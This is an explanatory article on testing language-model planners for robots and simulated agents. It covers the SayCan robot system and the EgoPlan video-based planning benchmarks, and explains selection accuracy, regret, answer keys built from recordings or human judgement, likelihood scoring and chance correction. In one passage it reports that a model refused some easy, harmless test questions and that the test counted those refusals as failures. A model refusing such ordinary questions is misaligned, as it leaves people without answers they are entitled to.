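# Testing language-model planners by comparing their chosen action with the best available one

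## What a language-model planner does and how choices can test it

A language-model planner is a language model that decides what a robot or simulated agent should do next. Some planners are vision-language models, which also take in images. Planners work on embodied tasks, which an agent completes by acting in a physical or simulated space, such as clearing a table or cooking in a kitchen. The planner chooses a step like "pick up the sponge", and a separate controller turns that step into movement.

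Researchers can test a planner by running the whole system and counting finished tasks, but that takes a robot or a simulator and a lot of time. A quicker method is to show the planner a situation, a goal and a short list of actions, and check whether it picks the best one. The list is called the candidate set, and the wrong options in it are distractors. An answer key, which may be a rule or a stored record, determines which option counts as correct. The planner's selection accuracy is the percentage of questions on which it picks that option. This percentage is more informative when the questions cover more of the planner's real job.

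### Planner and controller

In *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents*, Tang, Allen and colleagues (2026) separate an agent's planner from its controller. The planner maps observations to an instruction in ordinary language, and the controller maps that instruction and the current images to low-level actions. The controller also outputs a probability that the instruction is complete, which prompts the planner to issue the next one, so a single planner decision can cover many controller steps.

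Planning and control are split partly because of speed. Vision-language models are good at breaking a task into parts, but they generate text too slowly to steer a body moment by moment. Small trained controllers react fast but can't work out what "make lunch" involves. In seven game and simulator environments, including Atari and Minecraft, Tang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o did better on every task when it sent occasional instructions to a trained controller than when it produced the low-level actions directly.

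Google DeepMind's current robots divide the work in the same way. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes one model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that plans and tracks progress, and a second that converts images and language into motor control. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report testing the planner with three controllers: the real one, a simulated one, and a person operating the robot remotely. The human operator is a useful control condition because fewer failures can be attributed to clumsy movement when a skilled person controls the robot.

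Steps also differ in size between systems. In *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025), the planner chooses small moves such as "move ahead" and "rotate left". Planners in other systems choose whole skills, such as picking up a can. The same terms describe a choice in both cases.

### States, actions and plans

That vocabulary goes back to *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a technical note on automated problem solving, and most formal planning languages still build on it. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version, which requires only lists of facts.

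A state is the set of facts that are true now. A goal is also a set of facts, and the agent has reached it when the state contains all of them. Each action *a* comes with three lists:

- preconditions, pre(*a*): facts that must be true before the agent can do it;
- add effects, add(*a*): facts that become true afterwards;
- delete effects, del(*a*): facts that stop being true.

An action is applicable in state *s* if all its preconditions are in *s*, or pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*. Applying it gives a new state:

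*s′* = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

Applying an action removes its deleted facts from the state, adds its added facts, and leaves all other facts unchanged. A plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a state containing the goal, with each action applicable in the state where it is taken. A plan is optimal if no shorter plan exists.

In this simple version, an applicable action always works, but a real robot can satisfy every precondition for lifting a bowl and still drop it. An action is therefore executable only if its preconditions hold now and the agent's body and controller can perform it.

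### A bowl of soup

Suppose a one-armed robot must heat a bowl of soup. The bowl is in the open fridge, and the microwave is closed. The robot needs an empty hand to open the microwave, and its hand is currently empty. The goal is a single fact, "soup hot", and the microwave runs only with the bowl inside and the door shut. The planner has four options to choose from.

| Option | Preconditions | Applicable now? | Fewest actions to hot soup, counting this one |
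|---|---|---|---|
| A. Open the microwave | microwave closed, hand empty | Yes | 5 |
| B. Take the bowl | fridge open, bowl in fridge, hand empty | Yes | 7 |
| C. Put the bowl in the microwave | bowl in hand, microwave open | No | – |
| D. Open a drawer | drawer closed, hand empty | Yes | 6 |

The optimal plan is to open the microwave, take the bowl, put it in, close the door and start the machine, so A is the right first step.

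B is the tempting mistake because the robot does need to take the bowl, but only after opening the microwave. Taking it first deletes the fact "hand empty", which opening the microwave requires. The robot then has to set the bowl down before opening the door and pick it up again afterward, which adds two actions. Extra actions like these are one measure of regret, which is how much worse a choice is than the best one. C is impossible now, though it will be correct later. D wastes one action and changes nothing that matters.

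*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field by the AEI Team, says that a candidate action should advance the task, be executable now and leave suitable conditions for what follows. D fails the first requirement, C the second and B the third. B is the hardest error to catch because nothing goes wrong when the robot does it.

A is the best available option, but which option is best depends on what is on the list. If A were removed, the best remaining choice by number of actions would be to open a drawer.

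*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes a real case of the one-handed predicament. A one-armed kitchen robot running a system called SayCan had to fetch rice chips from a drawer and close the drawer afterwards. It took the chips out, put them on the counter, closed the drawer and picked the chips up again.

### Three things a successful step needs

When a robot works from a list in a real kitchen, a good step depends on three things. A good action has to be in the candidate set, the planner has to pick it, and the robot has to carry it out. If each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have been met, they multiply:

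P(good step) = P(good action in the set) × P(planner picks it) × P(it executes)

With made-up but reasonable values, the chance that the robot takes the right step is 0.90 × 0.87 × 0.80 = 0.63. The factors are the chances that the right action is among the options, that the planner then picks it, and that the robot then carries it out. Selection accuracy measures only the second. A multiple-choice test always includes the right answer, which sets the first factor to 1, and it doesn't test the third because no robot carries out the chosen action. A reader who takes 87% selection accuracy to mean that the robot takes the right step 87% of the time would overestimate its success rate by 24 percentage points in this example.

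The product can also be used to compare possible improvements. A planner that never chose wrongly would raise the result to 0.72, while improving execution from 0.80 to 0.95 with the same planner would raise it to 0.74.

The arithmetic counts only steps that go well, but a robot that takes the bowl too early can recover and still produce hot soup. The planner's 0.87 also depends on the particular collection of questions, so it applies to a kitchen only if the lists there are about as hard.

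Those lists come from several sources. An engineer may fix the robot's skills in advance, or a simulator benchmark may supply the actions its software allows. The planner may also propose its own options. Some designers then add conformal prediction, a statistical method for recognising when several options remain plausible and the robot should ask a person.

### Why testers use multiple choice

The main advantage of multiple-choice questions is that they are easy to mark, because a tester only has to compare the model's choice with the stored answer. Open answers need a checker, and Kokel and colleagues show that when a model may name any next action, verifying that the action leads towards the goal can be as hard as solving the planning problem. With a fixed list of actions, a tester can run thousands of questions on a new model without a robot, simulator or human judge, and every model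 is given the same options.

A narrow question can also isolate one ability. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024) point out in *ACPBench* that an agent can reach its goal without planning well. When a run fails, it may be unclear which part of the reasoning went wrong. Their text-only benchmark generates questions automatically from formal descriptions of 13 planning domains. For a question about which action is applicable, a program computes every applicable action in a state, picks one as the correct answer and picks the wrong options from the inapplicable actions, so the answer key is provably correct. The soup list would not work for that question because three of its four options are applicable, and picking the best of them requires comparing what each one leads to.

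*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the multiple-choice format to Frederick Kelly's Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1914. The US Army tried the format at scale in 1917, and machine scoring later removed the need to mark tests by hand. According to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Kelly later warned that such tests reduce learning to a search for shortcuts.

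Language researchers borrowed the multiple-choice format from school exams. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 questions that look much like next-action questions, each built from two consecutive video captions. The model reads the first caption and the opening of the second, then chooses among four endings. For instance, after a woman sits down at a piano on stage, the correct ending has her setting her fingers on the keys. The test is text-only. Unlike a planning test, it states no goal for the woman, so the right answer is what probably happens next, which may not be what she should do.

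Two objections to multiple-choice tests are fair for a planner that writes its own steps, but have less force for a robot that chooses from a list, as one of the first well-known robots to run on a large language model did. *Robobench* (2025), a benchmark for robot planners, makes the standard objection that real tasks have open-ended solutions. Balepur and colleagues add that recognising a good answer and producing one are separate skills, and that language models are not consistent across the two.

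### SayCan: choosing from a list on a real robot

Ahn and colleagues defined 551 skills for their kitchen robot, such as finding a sponge or opening a drawer, and used the more reliable ones in their experiments. Given an instruction, their system, SayCan, scored each available skill twice. A language model supplied the probability that the skill's description was a sensible next step, and a value function trained on robot experience supplied the probability that the skill would succeed from the current state. SayCan multiplied the two numbers and ran the skill with the highest product. It then added that skill to the text and scored the options again, repeating this until "done" scored highest. Because the language model only scored the options it was given, it could not propose any others. Ichter and Hausman (2022) count this as a safety benefit in *Towards Helpful Robots*.

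The second score made a large difference. On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, the language model alone chose a valid sequence of skills 67% of the time, and the combined system 84%. The gap was widest on 11 instructions where the right step depended on how far the task had progressed. On these, the language model alone scored 18% and the combined system 64%. In the soup kitchen, a value function of this kind would lower C's score, because the robot has no bowl to put anywhere. It would barely lower B's score, because the robot could take the bowl successfully and the problem would arise only at the next step.

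Ahn and colleagues reported planning and execution separately. Three people judged whether the chosen skills could carry out the instruction, and three watched the robot and judged whether it succeeded. Two votes out of three decided each case. Both scores cover whole tasks, so they aren't strictly selection accuracy, but they do separate choosing skills from executing them.

| SayCan setting | Valid plan | Task carried out |
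|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, 101 instructions | 84% | 74% |
| Real kitchen, 101 instructions | 81% | 60% |
| Drawer tasks, 21 instructions | 100% | 33% |

The planning success rate was 3 percentage points lower in the real kitchen than in the mock one, while the execution success rate was 14 points lower. A test of the planner's choices alone would have found nearly the same performance in both kitchens. On the drawer tasks, every plan was valid but two in three attempts failed, which Ahn and colleagues attributed to the controller for chained drawer movements.

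Much stronger models have not closed this gap. In *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), the StellarEdge AI team ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 210 simulated episodes covering 42 manipulation tasks. The model succeeded in 76.2% of episodes when it could move objects along a path it chose without using the robot arm, but in only 22.5% when it had to work the arm through the benchmark's standard interface. It usually identified the right object and destination, but the arm would miss a grasp by a few millimetres or catch the rim of a container. Some of the difference may be due to a lower reasoning setting in the standard-interface runs. The same model reached 59.2% when it worked the arm through the team's own software, which previews each motion and stops the robot when a movement goes off course.

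## Deciding which option is best and scoring the choice

A planner's selection accuracy is only as reliable as the answer key used to score it. Testers can build a key from a recording, counting whatever the person or robot did next as correct. They can also ask people to judge the options, or compute how much effort each option takes. These methods can give different answers to the same question. In the soup kitchen example, the computed answer is opening the microwave (A), but a recording of a person with two free hands could easily show them taking the bowl (B).

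### Computing the best option

Let h*(s) be the lowest total cost of reaching the goal from state *s*, and let c(a) be the cost of action *a*. The action is best if

c(a) + h*(s after a) = h*(s)

This means that taking the action and then finishing at the lowest possible cost has a total cost no higher than that of the best plan available now. If the left side is larger, the excess is the action's regret. In the soup example, every action has a cost of 1 and h* = 5.

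| Option | Cost of the action | Cheapest cost afterwards | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Open the microwave | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| B. Take the bowl | 1 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| C. Put the bowl in the microwave | not applicable | – | – | – |
| D. Open a drawer | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Kokel and colleagues use this test in *ACPBench Hard*, where each action also counts as one step. They count an action as correct if it brings the goal one step closer. Opening the microwave reduces the distance to the goal from 5 to 4, opening a drawer leaves it at 5, and taking the bowl raises it to 6. Because several first steps may be equally good, they store every correct action they have found, along with actions known not to help. They run a planning program again only if a model's answer is an applicable action on neither list.

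The formula compares an option with the best plan overall, even if that plan's first step is missing from the list. With A removed, opening a drawer is the best option left. Its regret against h* is still 1, but its regret against the best option on the list is 0. The first figure measures how much worse off the robot is, while the second is fairer to the planner, which had no chance to pick A. Reporting both shows how much of the regret comes from the list and how much from the planner's choice.

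Regret also distinguishes between mistakes that count equally toward accuracy. Two planners might each answer 80 of 100 questions like this one correctly. If one always errs by opening a drawer and the other by taking the bowl, the first wastes 20 actions in total and the second wastes 40.

Option C needs a separate rule because the formula has no value for an action that cannot be taken. If the attempt fails harmlessly and uses up one action, its regret is 1, the same as opening a drawer. A tester who cares about safety might prefer to count such choices separately. Regret is infinite when an action leads to a dead end, such as when the robot drops the only bowl of soup, because no plan can then reach the goal. Measuring regret as lost chance of success avoids this, since the loss can never exceed 100 percentage points.

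When a task has a simulator but no formal description from which to compute h*, a tester can run each option and compare the results. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) applies this method to world models, which predict the results of actions and are not language models. The experimenters collected sets of 64 candidate action sequences in four simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, executed candidates, and reported normalised regret, where 0 matches the best candidate and 1 matches a random pick. The world models did better than a random pick on three of the four tasks.

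The same scale works for the soup question. A random pick among the three applicable options has an average regret of (0 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1, so opening a drawer is as bad as guessing on average, and taking the bowl is twice as bad.

### Answer keys from recordings

Most real kitchens have neither a formal description nor a simulator, so many testers use recordings. EgoPlan-Bench takes its answers from first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks. *Robix* (2025), which describes a planning model for robots, takes the correct next action from robot recordings. Its developers sampled 400 questions and had a language model write wrong options that differed slightly from the recorded action, such as in the object or the destination. They checked the options by hand and kept 381 questions.

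A recording is an easy source for an answer key, but it only shows what somebody did, not that the alternatives were worse. Suppose the fridge in the soup kitchen is still closed. The shortest plan takes six actions and can begin with either the fridge or the microwave. Either choice leaves five actions, so both have a regret of 0, but a key taken from the recording counts only one as correct.

When two actions are equally good, scoring a planner against the one people chose can greatly lower its score. If half the people in the recordings open the fridge first and half open the microwave first, a planner that always starts with the same one will score about 50% on such questions, although it never wastes an action. If everyone opens the fridge first out of habit, a planner that starts with the microwave will score zero. A different measure could break the tie. For example, if it included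 the time the fridge stands open, starting with the microwave would be better.

One solution is to accept several answers. *ProMQA-Assembly* (Hasegawa, Imrattanatrai and colleagues, 2025) contains questions about videos of people assembling toys, such as "What is the next step now?", with an average of 2.2 answers per question. It also includes 81 task graphs, which show the steps of a task and which steps must come before others. A step becomes possible once all its prerequisites are complete. *Ego-Exo4D* (2023), a collection of first- and third-person videos of skilled activities, uses task graphs in the same way to list every next step whose prerequisites have already appeared in the video.

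These graphs handle ties well, but they show only which steps are possible, not which lead to the fewest actions overall. A graph for heating soup would show that the microwave must be open, and the bowl in hand, before the bowl can go in. It would probably not require opening the microwave before picking up the bowl, because a person can do these in either order. An answer key based on that graph would accept B, even though B takes the one-armed robot two extra actions. The formal description excludes B only because it includes the fact "hand empty".

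Recordings of people have the same problem. Someone with two hands can hold the bowl in one and open the microwave with the other, so taking the bowl first is fine for them, but this robot shouldn't copy it. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey, calls this kind of mismatch the embodiment gap. Human hands and robot grippers differ in shape, movement and how they make contact with objects, so even a perfectly understood human demonstration may not translate into robot actions. Recordings of the robot itself, like those in *Robix*, largely avoid this gap, although they can still fail to show when two actions are equally good.

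A robot working alongside a person may also need to do something different from what the person does. *ProAct* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone taking a full bag out of a bin, who will tie the bag next. If the robot predicts this step and tries to do it too, it will get in the way. It would save time by fetching a new bag instead.

Zhu and colleagues use task graphs to identify the robot's options. The robot may take any unfinished step whose prerequisites are complete, or it may wait. To build each graph, they had GPT-4o propose one dependency at a time, and a program checked that the graph had no loops or dead ends. People then reviewed all the graphs. The answer key is partly computed, but its quality still depends on whether the reviewers noticed missing or mistaken dependencies.

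### Answer keys from human judgement

Human judgement is most useful when the quality of an action is hard to express as a number. *RobotEQ* (2026) tests whether robot behaviours are appropriate in a given scene, which is partly a social question. At least three annotators label each behaviour as proper, improper or invalid. When they disagree too much, experts decide whether to discard the behaviour. The developers also remove behaviours that a model could judge without seeing the image.

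*RobotEQ-Video* (2026) is stricter. Four annotators judge each action independently, and the developers keep only the actions with strong consensus. This makes the answer key more trustworthy, but the score covers only clear cases, and a robot in someone's home will also face unclear ones.

Agreement can also come partly from how developers choose annotators. For *RobotEQ-Video*, the developers gave each applicant 20 trial samples and rejected applicants whose agreement scores were below the group average. The eight who remained were more likely to agree with one another, whether or not they were better judges. To reduce cultural bias, the developers used videos of Chinese people and recruited Chinese annotators, so the labels are a better guide to what is appropriate in China than elsewhere.

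An annotator also has to judge each action from the position of the person who would take it. *EgoGapBench* (2026) shows a model an image with several people in it and asks what the person behind the camera should do. Some wrong options describe what another visible person is already doing. Others suit the activity but would require standing somewhere else. An annotator who asked only whether an action made sense in the scene could mark either kind as correct.

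Another approach is to revise questions until only one answer is right. For *Towards End-to-End Embodied Decision Making via Multi-modal Large Language Model* (2023), annotators wrote questions about images and then read ChatGPT's answers and explanations. If an answer differed from the key but seemed acceptable, they could refine the question or the key. This is a practical way to find equally good answers that the annotators overlooked, but a test that keeps only questions with one right answer may underrepresent ordinary housework, which often has several good next steps.

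People are less reliable judges of efficiency. In the soup example, an annotator could easily approve of taking the bowl, because to see the problem they would have to notice that the robot has one arm and trace the next six actions. Where a good formal model exists, it is better to compute the most efficient action than to ask annotators to pick it. Annotators are more useful for questions about manners, safety or preference, which the formal model usually leaves out.

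### Regret under uncertainty

The soup calculation assumes that the planner has the location of every object. When some locations are missing, luck can make a good decision turn out badly or a poor one succeed. The key should therefore compare expected results, given the information the planner had when it chose.

Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, does this in a text-only test with 60 small fictional worlds. In each world, an agent may read some records, travel back in time and make a limited number of changes. Every world is small enough for a program to work through all the possibilities. The program uses expectimax, a method that averages over chance events and assumes the best choice whenever the agent has to decide. If *o* stands for the records read so far, the regret of action *a* is

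regret = V*(o) − Q(o, a)

V*(o) is the highest chance of success the agent can still achieve. Q(o, a) is its chance of success if it takes action *a* now and plays perfectly afterwards. Zhang scores an episode by adding up the regret of each step. An agent that gives an invalid action may try again, but after three invalid attempts Zhang counts the episode as a failure with full regret.

In one world, a dance can go ahead only if someone loaded a dragon head onto a van and the dancers go to the right gate. The head is forgotten seven times in ten, but the agent can go back in time and load it. One record names the gate, and another is a photo, taken after the van left, that shows whether the head is still in the hall. Reading the records is harmless under one version of the rules, but under the other, which Zhang calls the lock rule, anything the agent has read stays true after it travels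 back.

Under the lock rule, the agent should find out the gate, ignore the photo and load the head, which succeeds every time. If it looks at the photo first, there is a 70% chance that it sees the head still in the hall and can no longer load it. V* is 1 and Q for looking is 0.3, so looking has a regret of 0.7. A test that counted only successes would still give the agent credit for the three times in ten that it succeeds.

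Thirty of the worlds contain a trap like the photo. Five models played each of them 12 times under the lock rule.

| Model | Episodes in which it read the trap | Success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 45% |
| Optimal policy | 0% | 91% |

The middle three models, Haiku, Luna and Sonnet, played almost perfectly under the harmless rule, with a regret below 0.001. Under the lock rule, at least 97% of their regret came from the decision to read rather than from what they did after travelling back. Adding a sentence to the rule saying that reading can make some changes impossible cut their trap reads by between a third and a half. When Zhang put the same reminder under every record, their trap-read rates fell to between 1% and 6%.

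The exact rates deserve less weight than the scoring method because a language model drafted the worlds, other runs of the same model checked them, and no human has validated them yet. Rewording the lock rule also raised Sonnet's rate of trap reads by 21 percentage points.

Expected regret can have two causes. The planner may choose badly given what it believes, or it may lack information that would have led to a better choice. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, split it accordingly:

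expected regret = R + I

R is how much worse the chosen action is than the best single action, given the planner's beliefs. I is how much the planner could gain by learning the true state before choosing.

Suppose a robot is looking for soup behind two closed doors, and it assigns an 80% probability to the fridge and 20% to the cupboard. Opening the wrong door wastes one action. If the robot opens the fridge, its expected regret is 0.2, all of it due to missing information. If it opens the cupboard, its expected regret is 0.8. Missing information still accounts for 0.2 of that, which better cameras would reduce. The other 0.6 comes from choosing the door it rated less likely, and only a better decision would remove it.

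Okcu and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, in a maze drawn as text. The model had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs by training small classifiers, called probes, to read its position and other facts from its internal activations. They estimated its values by working out which preferences would best explain its moves. They then compared the moves it made when forced to choose before reasoning with those it made after reasoning, over 3,194 decisions.

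| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Acting badly on a belief (R) | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Lacking information (I) | 0.214 | 0.314 |

The part of regret due to acting badly on a belief fell by 43%, but the part due to missing information rose, so total regret fell by only 15%. After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its estimated beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become less precise.

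These numbers depend on two layers of estimation. The model could see the whole maze, so a rise in I may partly mean that the probes became worse at reading its activations. On unseen states, the estimated values predicted only 29% of its moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Okcu and colleagues also fitted separate values before and after reasoning, so the two columns may not be on the same scale. More direct evidence comes from three examples in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

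### Reading the model's choice

Even with a perfect answer key, the tester has to work out which option the model chose. The simplest method is to ask the model for the letter of its choice. This is easy to mark, but some models favour certain positions in the list, and some outputs contain no letter. *EgoTL* (2026), a benchmark based on first-person videos of household tasks, excludes such outputs from the score in its action-recognition test.

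Excluding invalid outputs can raise a planner's measured accuracy. Suppose a model gives a valid letter on 900 of 1,000 questions and gets 720 right. Its accuracy is 80% if the tester excludes the invalid outputs and 72% if the tester counts them as wrong. The lower figure is more relevant to a robot, which has no action to carry out when the planner fails to name one.

Testers can also ask for the text of the option, as *EgoTL* does for its next-action questions. The tester then has to match the output to the list. Exact matching would reject "open the microwave door" when the option says "open the microwave". A language model can compare them more flexibly, but it can make mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade answers to easy text and image questions. Another model reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged only 3% as possibly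 correct.

In a third method, the tester calculates how likely the model is to produce each option and takes the most likely one, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. SayCan's language model scored skills this way. The method always yields a choice, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't fully provide.

Likelihood scoring is also sensitive to length. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of an option is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each additional token can only keep the product the same or make it smaller, so longer options tend to lose. A common correction is to average the log-probabilities:

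S(a) = (1/|a|) × Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Here |a| is the number of tokens in the option. Averaging removes the automatic penalty for length, but it can favour long options with predictable endings. The following example uses invented probabilities and treats each word as one token.

| Option | Words | Probability of each word | Product | Per-word average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
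| Open microwave | 2 | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.30 |
| Put the bowl in the microwave | 6 | 0.60 | 0.047 | 0.60 |

Opening the microwave, the correct action, scores higher under the product. Putting in a bowl that the model isn't holding scores higher under the average. If the tester rescales the two scores to add up to 100%, the bowl option, which is longer, gets 34% with the product and 67% with the average. Because the scoring method alone can change which action the same model is said to choose, a tester who uses likelihoods should say which version they used, and ideally report both.

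Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents*, use both versions. They took 165 decision points from ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents explore through text. At each point they scored up to 16 possible actions, plus a distractor that was relevant to the task but impossible at that moment, and rescaled the scores to add up to 1. Repeating a noun from the distractor up to eight times in the model's written instructions increased the model's preference for the distractor, even though the situation was the same.

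Yang and colleagues point out that this preference differs from the probability that the model would produce the distractor if it could write anything. Suppose a model has a 0.09% chance of writing one option word for word and a 0.01% chance of writing the other, because it would normally phrase both differently. Its preference for the first, after rescaling over these two options, is 90%.

Yang and colleagues ran another experiment to test whether the effect also appeared in generated actions. This time the competing action was possible and the model wrote its own choice. Repetition again made the model pick the competing action more often. The effect had the same direction with both methods, but this doesn't show that the rescaled preference predicts how often a robot would make the mistake.

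### Correcting for guessing

A score of 70% means more when there are more options to choose from. With *N* options and one correct answer, random guessing gives an expected accuracy of 1/N. The usual correction is

corrected score = (accuracy − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

Accuracy corrected for chance is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60 with four options, but (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.40 with two. The correction matters when a benchmark has several formats. *EgoGapBench* has versions with three and four options, and 70% would become 0.55 with three and 0.60 with four.

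If the key accepts more than one answer, the chance level rises. With the fridge closed, two of four options might be equally good, so a random guess would be right half the time. An accuracy of 70% on such questions gives a score of only 0.40 after correcting for chance. If a test mixes different kinds of question, the tester can average the chance levels of all the questions.

The correction assumes that a planner that is guessing is equally likely to pick any option. In the soup question, a planner might rule out putting a bowl it isn't holding into a closed microwave, but have no basis for choosing among the other three options. If it guesses among those three, it will be right 33% of the time and have a corrected score of 0.11. That score reflects some knowledge of preconditions, but no ability to compare the consequences of actions.

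### Consistency across tries and variants

Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model would give the same answer if asked again. A planner that is right on five out of six tries at every question has the same accuracy as one that always gets the same five of six questions right and fails the sixth. The second planner's weakness is easier to find and work around.

Kelly and colleagues measured consistency with 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture. They grouped the questions into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The variants kept the same logic but might have renamed things, reordered clauses or a different image layout. Each model answered every question six times. The questions don't test planning, but the method would work for questions that do.

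If *c* of the six answers are correct, ordinary accuracy on that question is c/6. The stricter measure is the probability that four answers drawn from the six are all correct:

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. With five correct answers out of six, accuracy is 83% but pass^4 is C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%. Kelly and colleagues multiply the pass^4 values for the four questions in a family to estimate the chance of getting all 16 answers right. A model that got five of six answers right on every question in the family would score just over 1%.

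The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries. On the family measure, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Differences between models were much larger on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 29.4 percentage points, compared with 6.6 on single tries.

Some of that gap arises because the test counts refusals as failures. Without the refusals, Opus's family score would have been 67.4% instead of 63.0%. The questions are also harder for models than a random sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues selected ones that at least one model had already got wrong.

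If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the family measure came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right. Repeating a question reveals only these occasional failures, so testers need different questions to find the consistent ones.

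Close variants of a question are useful because a model can fail one and pass the rest. For each of the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the four-variant families with any failure had exactly one problem variant, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three variants produced 11 wrong answers in 324 tries, so a tester using any one of them alone would have seen almost no sign of a problem.

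## Next-action questions built from video

A first-person video of someone cooking can be turned into a series of planning questions, because at any moment the camera shows roughly what the person can see, and the next few seconds show what they chose to do. *EgoPlan-Bench* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2023) contains 4,939 multiple-choice questions made from recordings like this, and later benchmarks have built on its method.

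### How EgoPlan-Bench makes a question

The videos come from Epic-Kitchens and Ego4D, two large collections of unscripted daily activity. Both include narrations, which are short timestamped descriptions of each action. Epic-Kitchens narrations already consist of a verb and an object, such as "open yogurt". Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to convert Ego4D's sentences to the same form.

Narrations list what a person did but not what they were trying to achieve. To extract goals, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 read the narrations and divide each video into an overall goal, subgoals and smaller subgoals. For example, it split making breakfast into making coffee and making toast, and split making coffee into brewing it and adding milk. Since a whole short video may be no more complicated than a small part of a long one, the researchers pooled the goals from all three levels and kept those that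 took between 4 and 20 actions.

Every action under a goal can then become a question, so a goal with 10 actions yields 10 questions. The planner receives the goal in words, the video from the start of the task, and a final frame showing the current view. The video stops half a second before the next action begins, because a hand already reaching for a tap would give away the answer.

The three distractors are other actions picked at random from the same goal. If the video shows a person heating soup, the four options might be opening the microwave, taking the bowl, putting the bowl in and closing the door. All four belong to the task, so choosing the right one requires working out how far this person has got, as well as knowing how people heat soup.

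Random distractors can produce questions with two good answers or none, so ten annotators working in pairs checked every question, each choosing an answer independently. The right option had to advance the goal and involve objects clearly visible in the current view. Annotators could skip a question if it had more than one reasonable answer, although their instructions also said to prefer the action that should come earliest. Chen and colleagues kept a question only if both annotators chose the action in the recording. They paid the annotators about $2,500 in total, or roughly 50 cents per question kept.

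This check removes many, but not all, of the ties that make recorded answer keys unreliable. It also means that two people have already answered every question correctly, so when a planner fails on a quarter of the questions, missing information in the video is unlikely to be the cause.

### What EgoPlan-Bench2 changed

EgoPlan-Bench consists mostly of kitchen tasks. *EgoPlan-Bench2* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses Ego4D to cover 24 kinds of activity, including laundry, gardening, laboratory work and blacksmithing. It is smaller, with 1,321 questions from 1,113 videos.

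Qiu and colleagues considered asking for a whole sequence of actions but asked only for the next one, for two reasons. First, people adjust their decisions as they go, and a planner that must produce the full sequence at once can't respond to what it sees along the way. Second, errors accumulate over a sequence, so it makes sense for a model to master single actions first. Neither reason shows that a planner that chooses single actions well will finish tasks, so that claim needs separate evidence.

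They also filtered the questions more strictly. They chose the current view from five frames, taken a quarter of a second apart around the start of the next action. They rejected any frame that let a vision-language model name the next action from that frame alone, and any that didn't clearly show the objects needed for the action. They also removed questions that GPT-4 could answer from the text alone. GPT-4 sorted the actions under each goal by meaning, so that no distractor would be a near copy of the right answer.

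After this filtering, a high score is better evidence that a planner has followed the video. The filtering also removes decisions that are obvious from the current view, and a household robot would often face such decisions. A planner's score on EgoPlan-Bench2 may therefore understate how often it would choose well over a whole task.

Qiu and colleagues then tested how much of the difficulty lies in working out what has already happened. They gave 869 of the questions to GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that takes images. It scored 32.8% from the video alone and 51.7% when they added a correct written list of the actions so far. With a list that GPT-4V had written itself from the video, it scored only 36.7%. This suggests that GPT-4V was much better at using a history than at extracting one from video. It still got almost half the questions wrong with the correct list, so misreading the past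 was not its only problem.

### Variants in BEAR and EgoTL

*BEAR* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests 14 skills that an embodied agent needs, including predicting the next action. Its next-action questions draw on both EgoPlan benchmarks and the video collections behind them. Unlike EgoPlan's questions, they can offer moving to another place, such as going to the toaster, or "none of the above" as options. In one example, someone is preparing hot water and testing its temperature, and the options are to put down the kettle, pick it up, pour more water into the glass, or none of these.

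When "none of the above" is an option, the planner has to find the most plausible action and also judge whether it is good enough to take. This is closer to the situation of a real robot, whose candidate actions may not include a good one. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model Qi and colleagues tested, scored 61% on next-action prediction. People scored 92% on a smaller sample.

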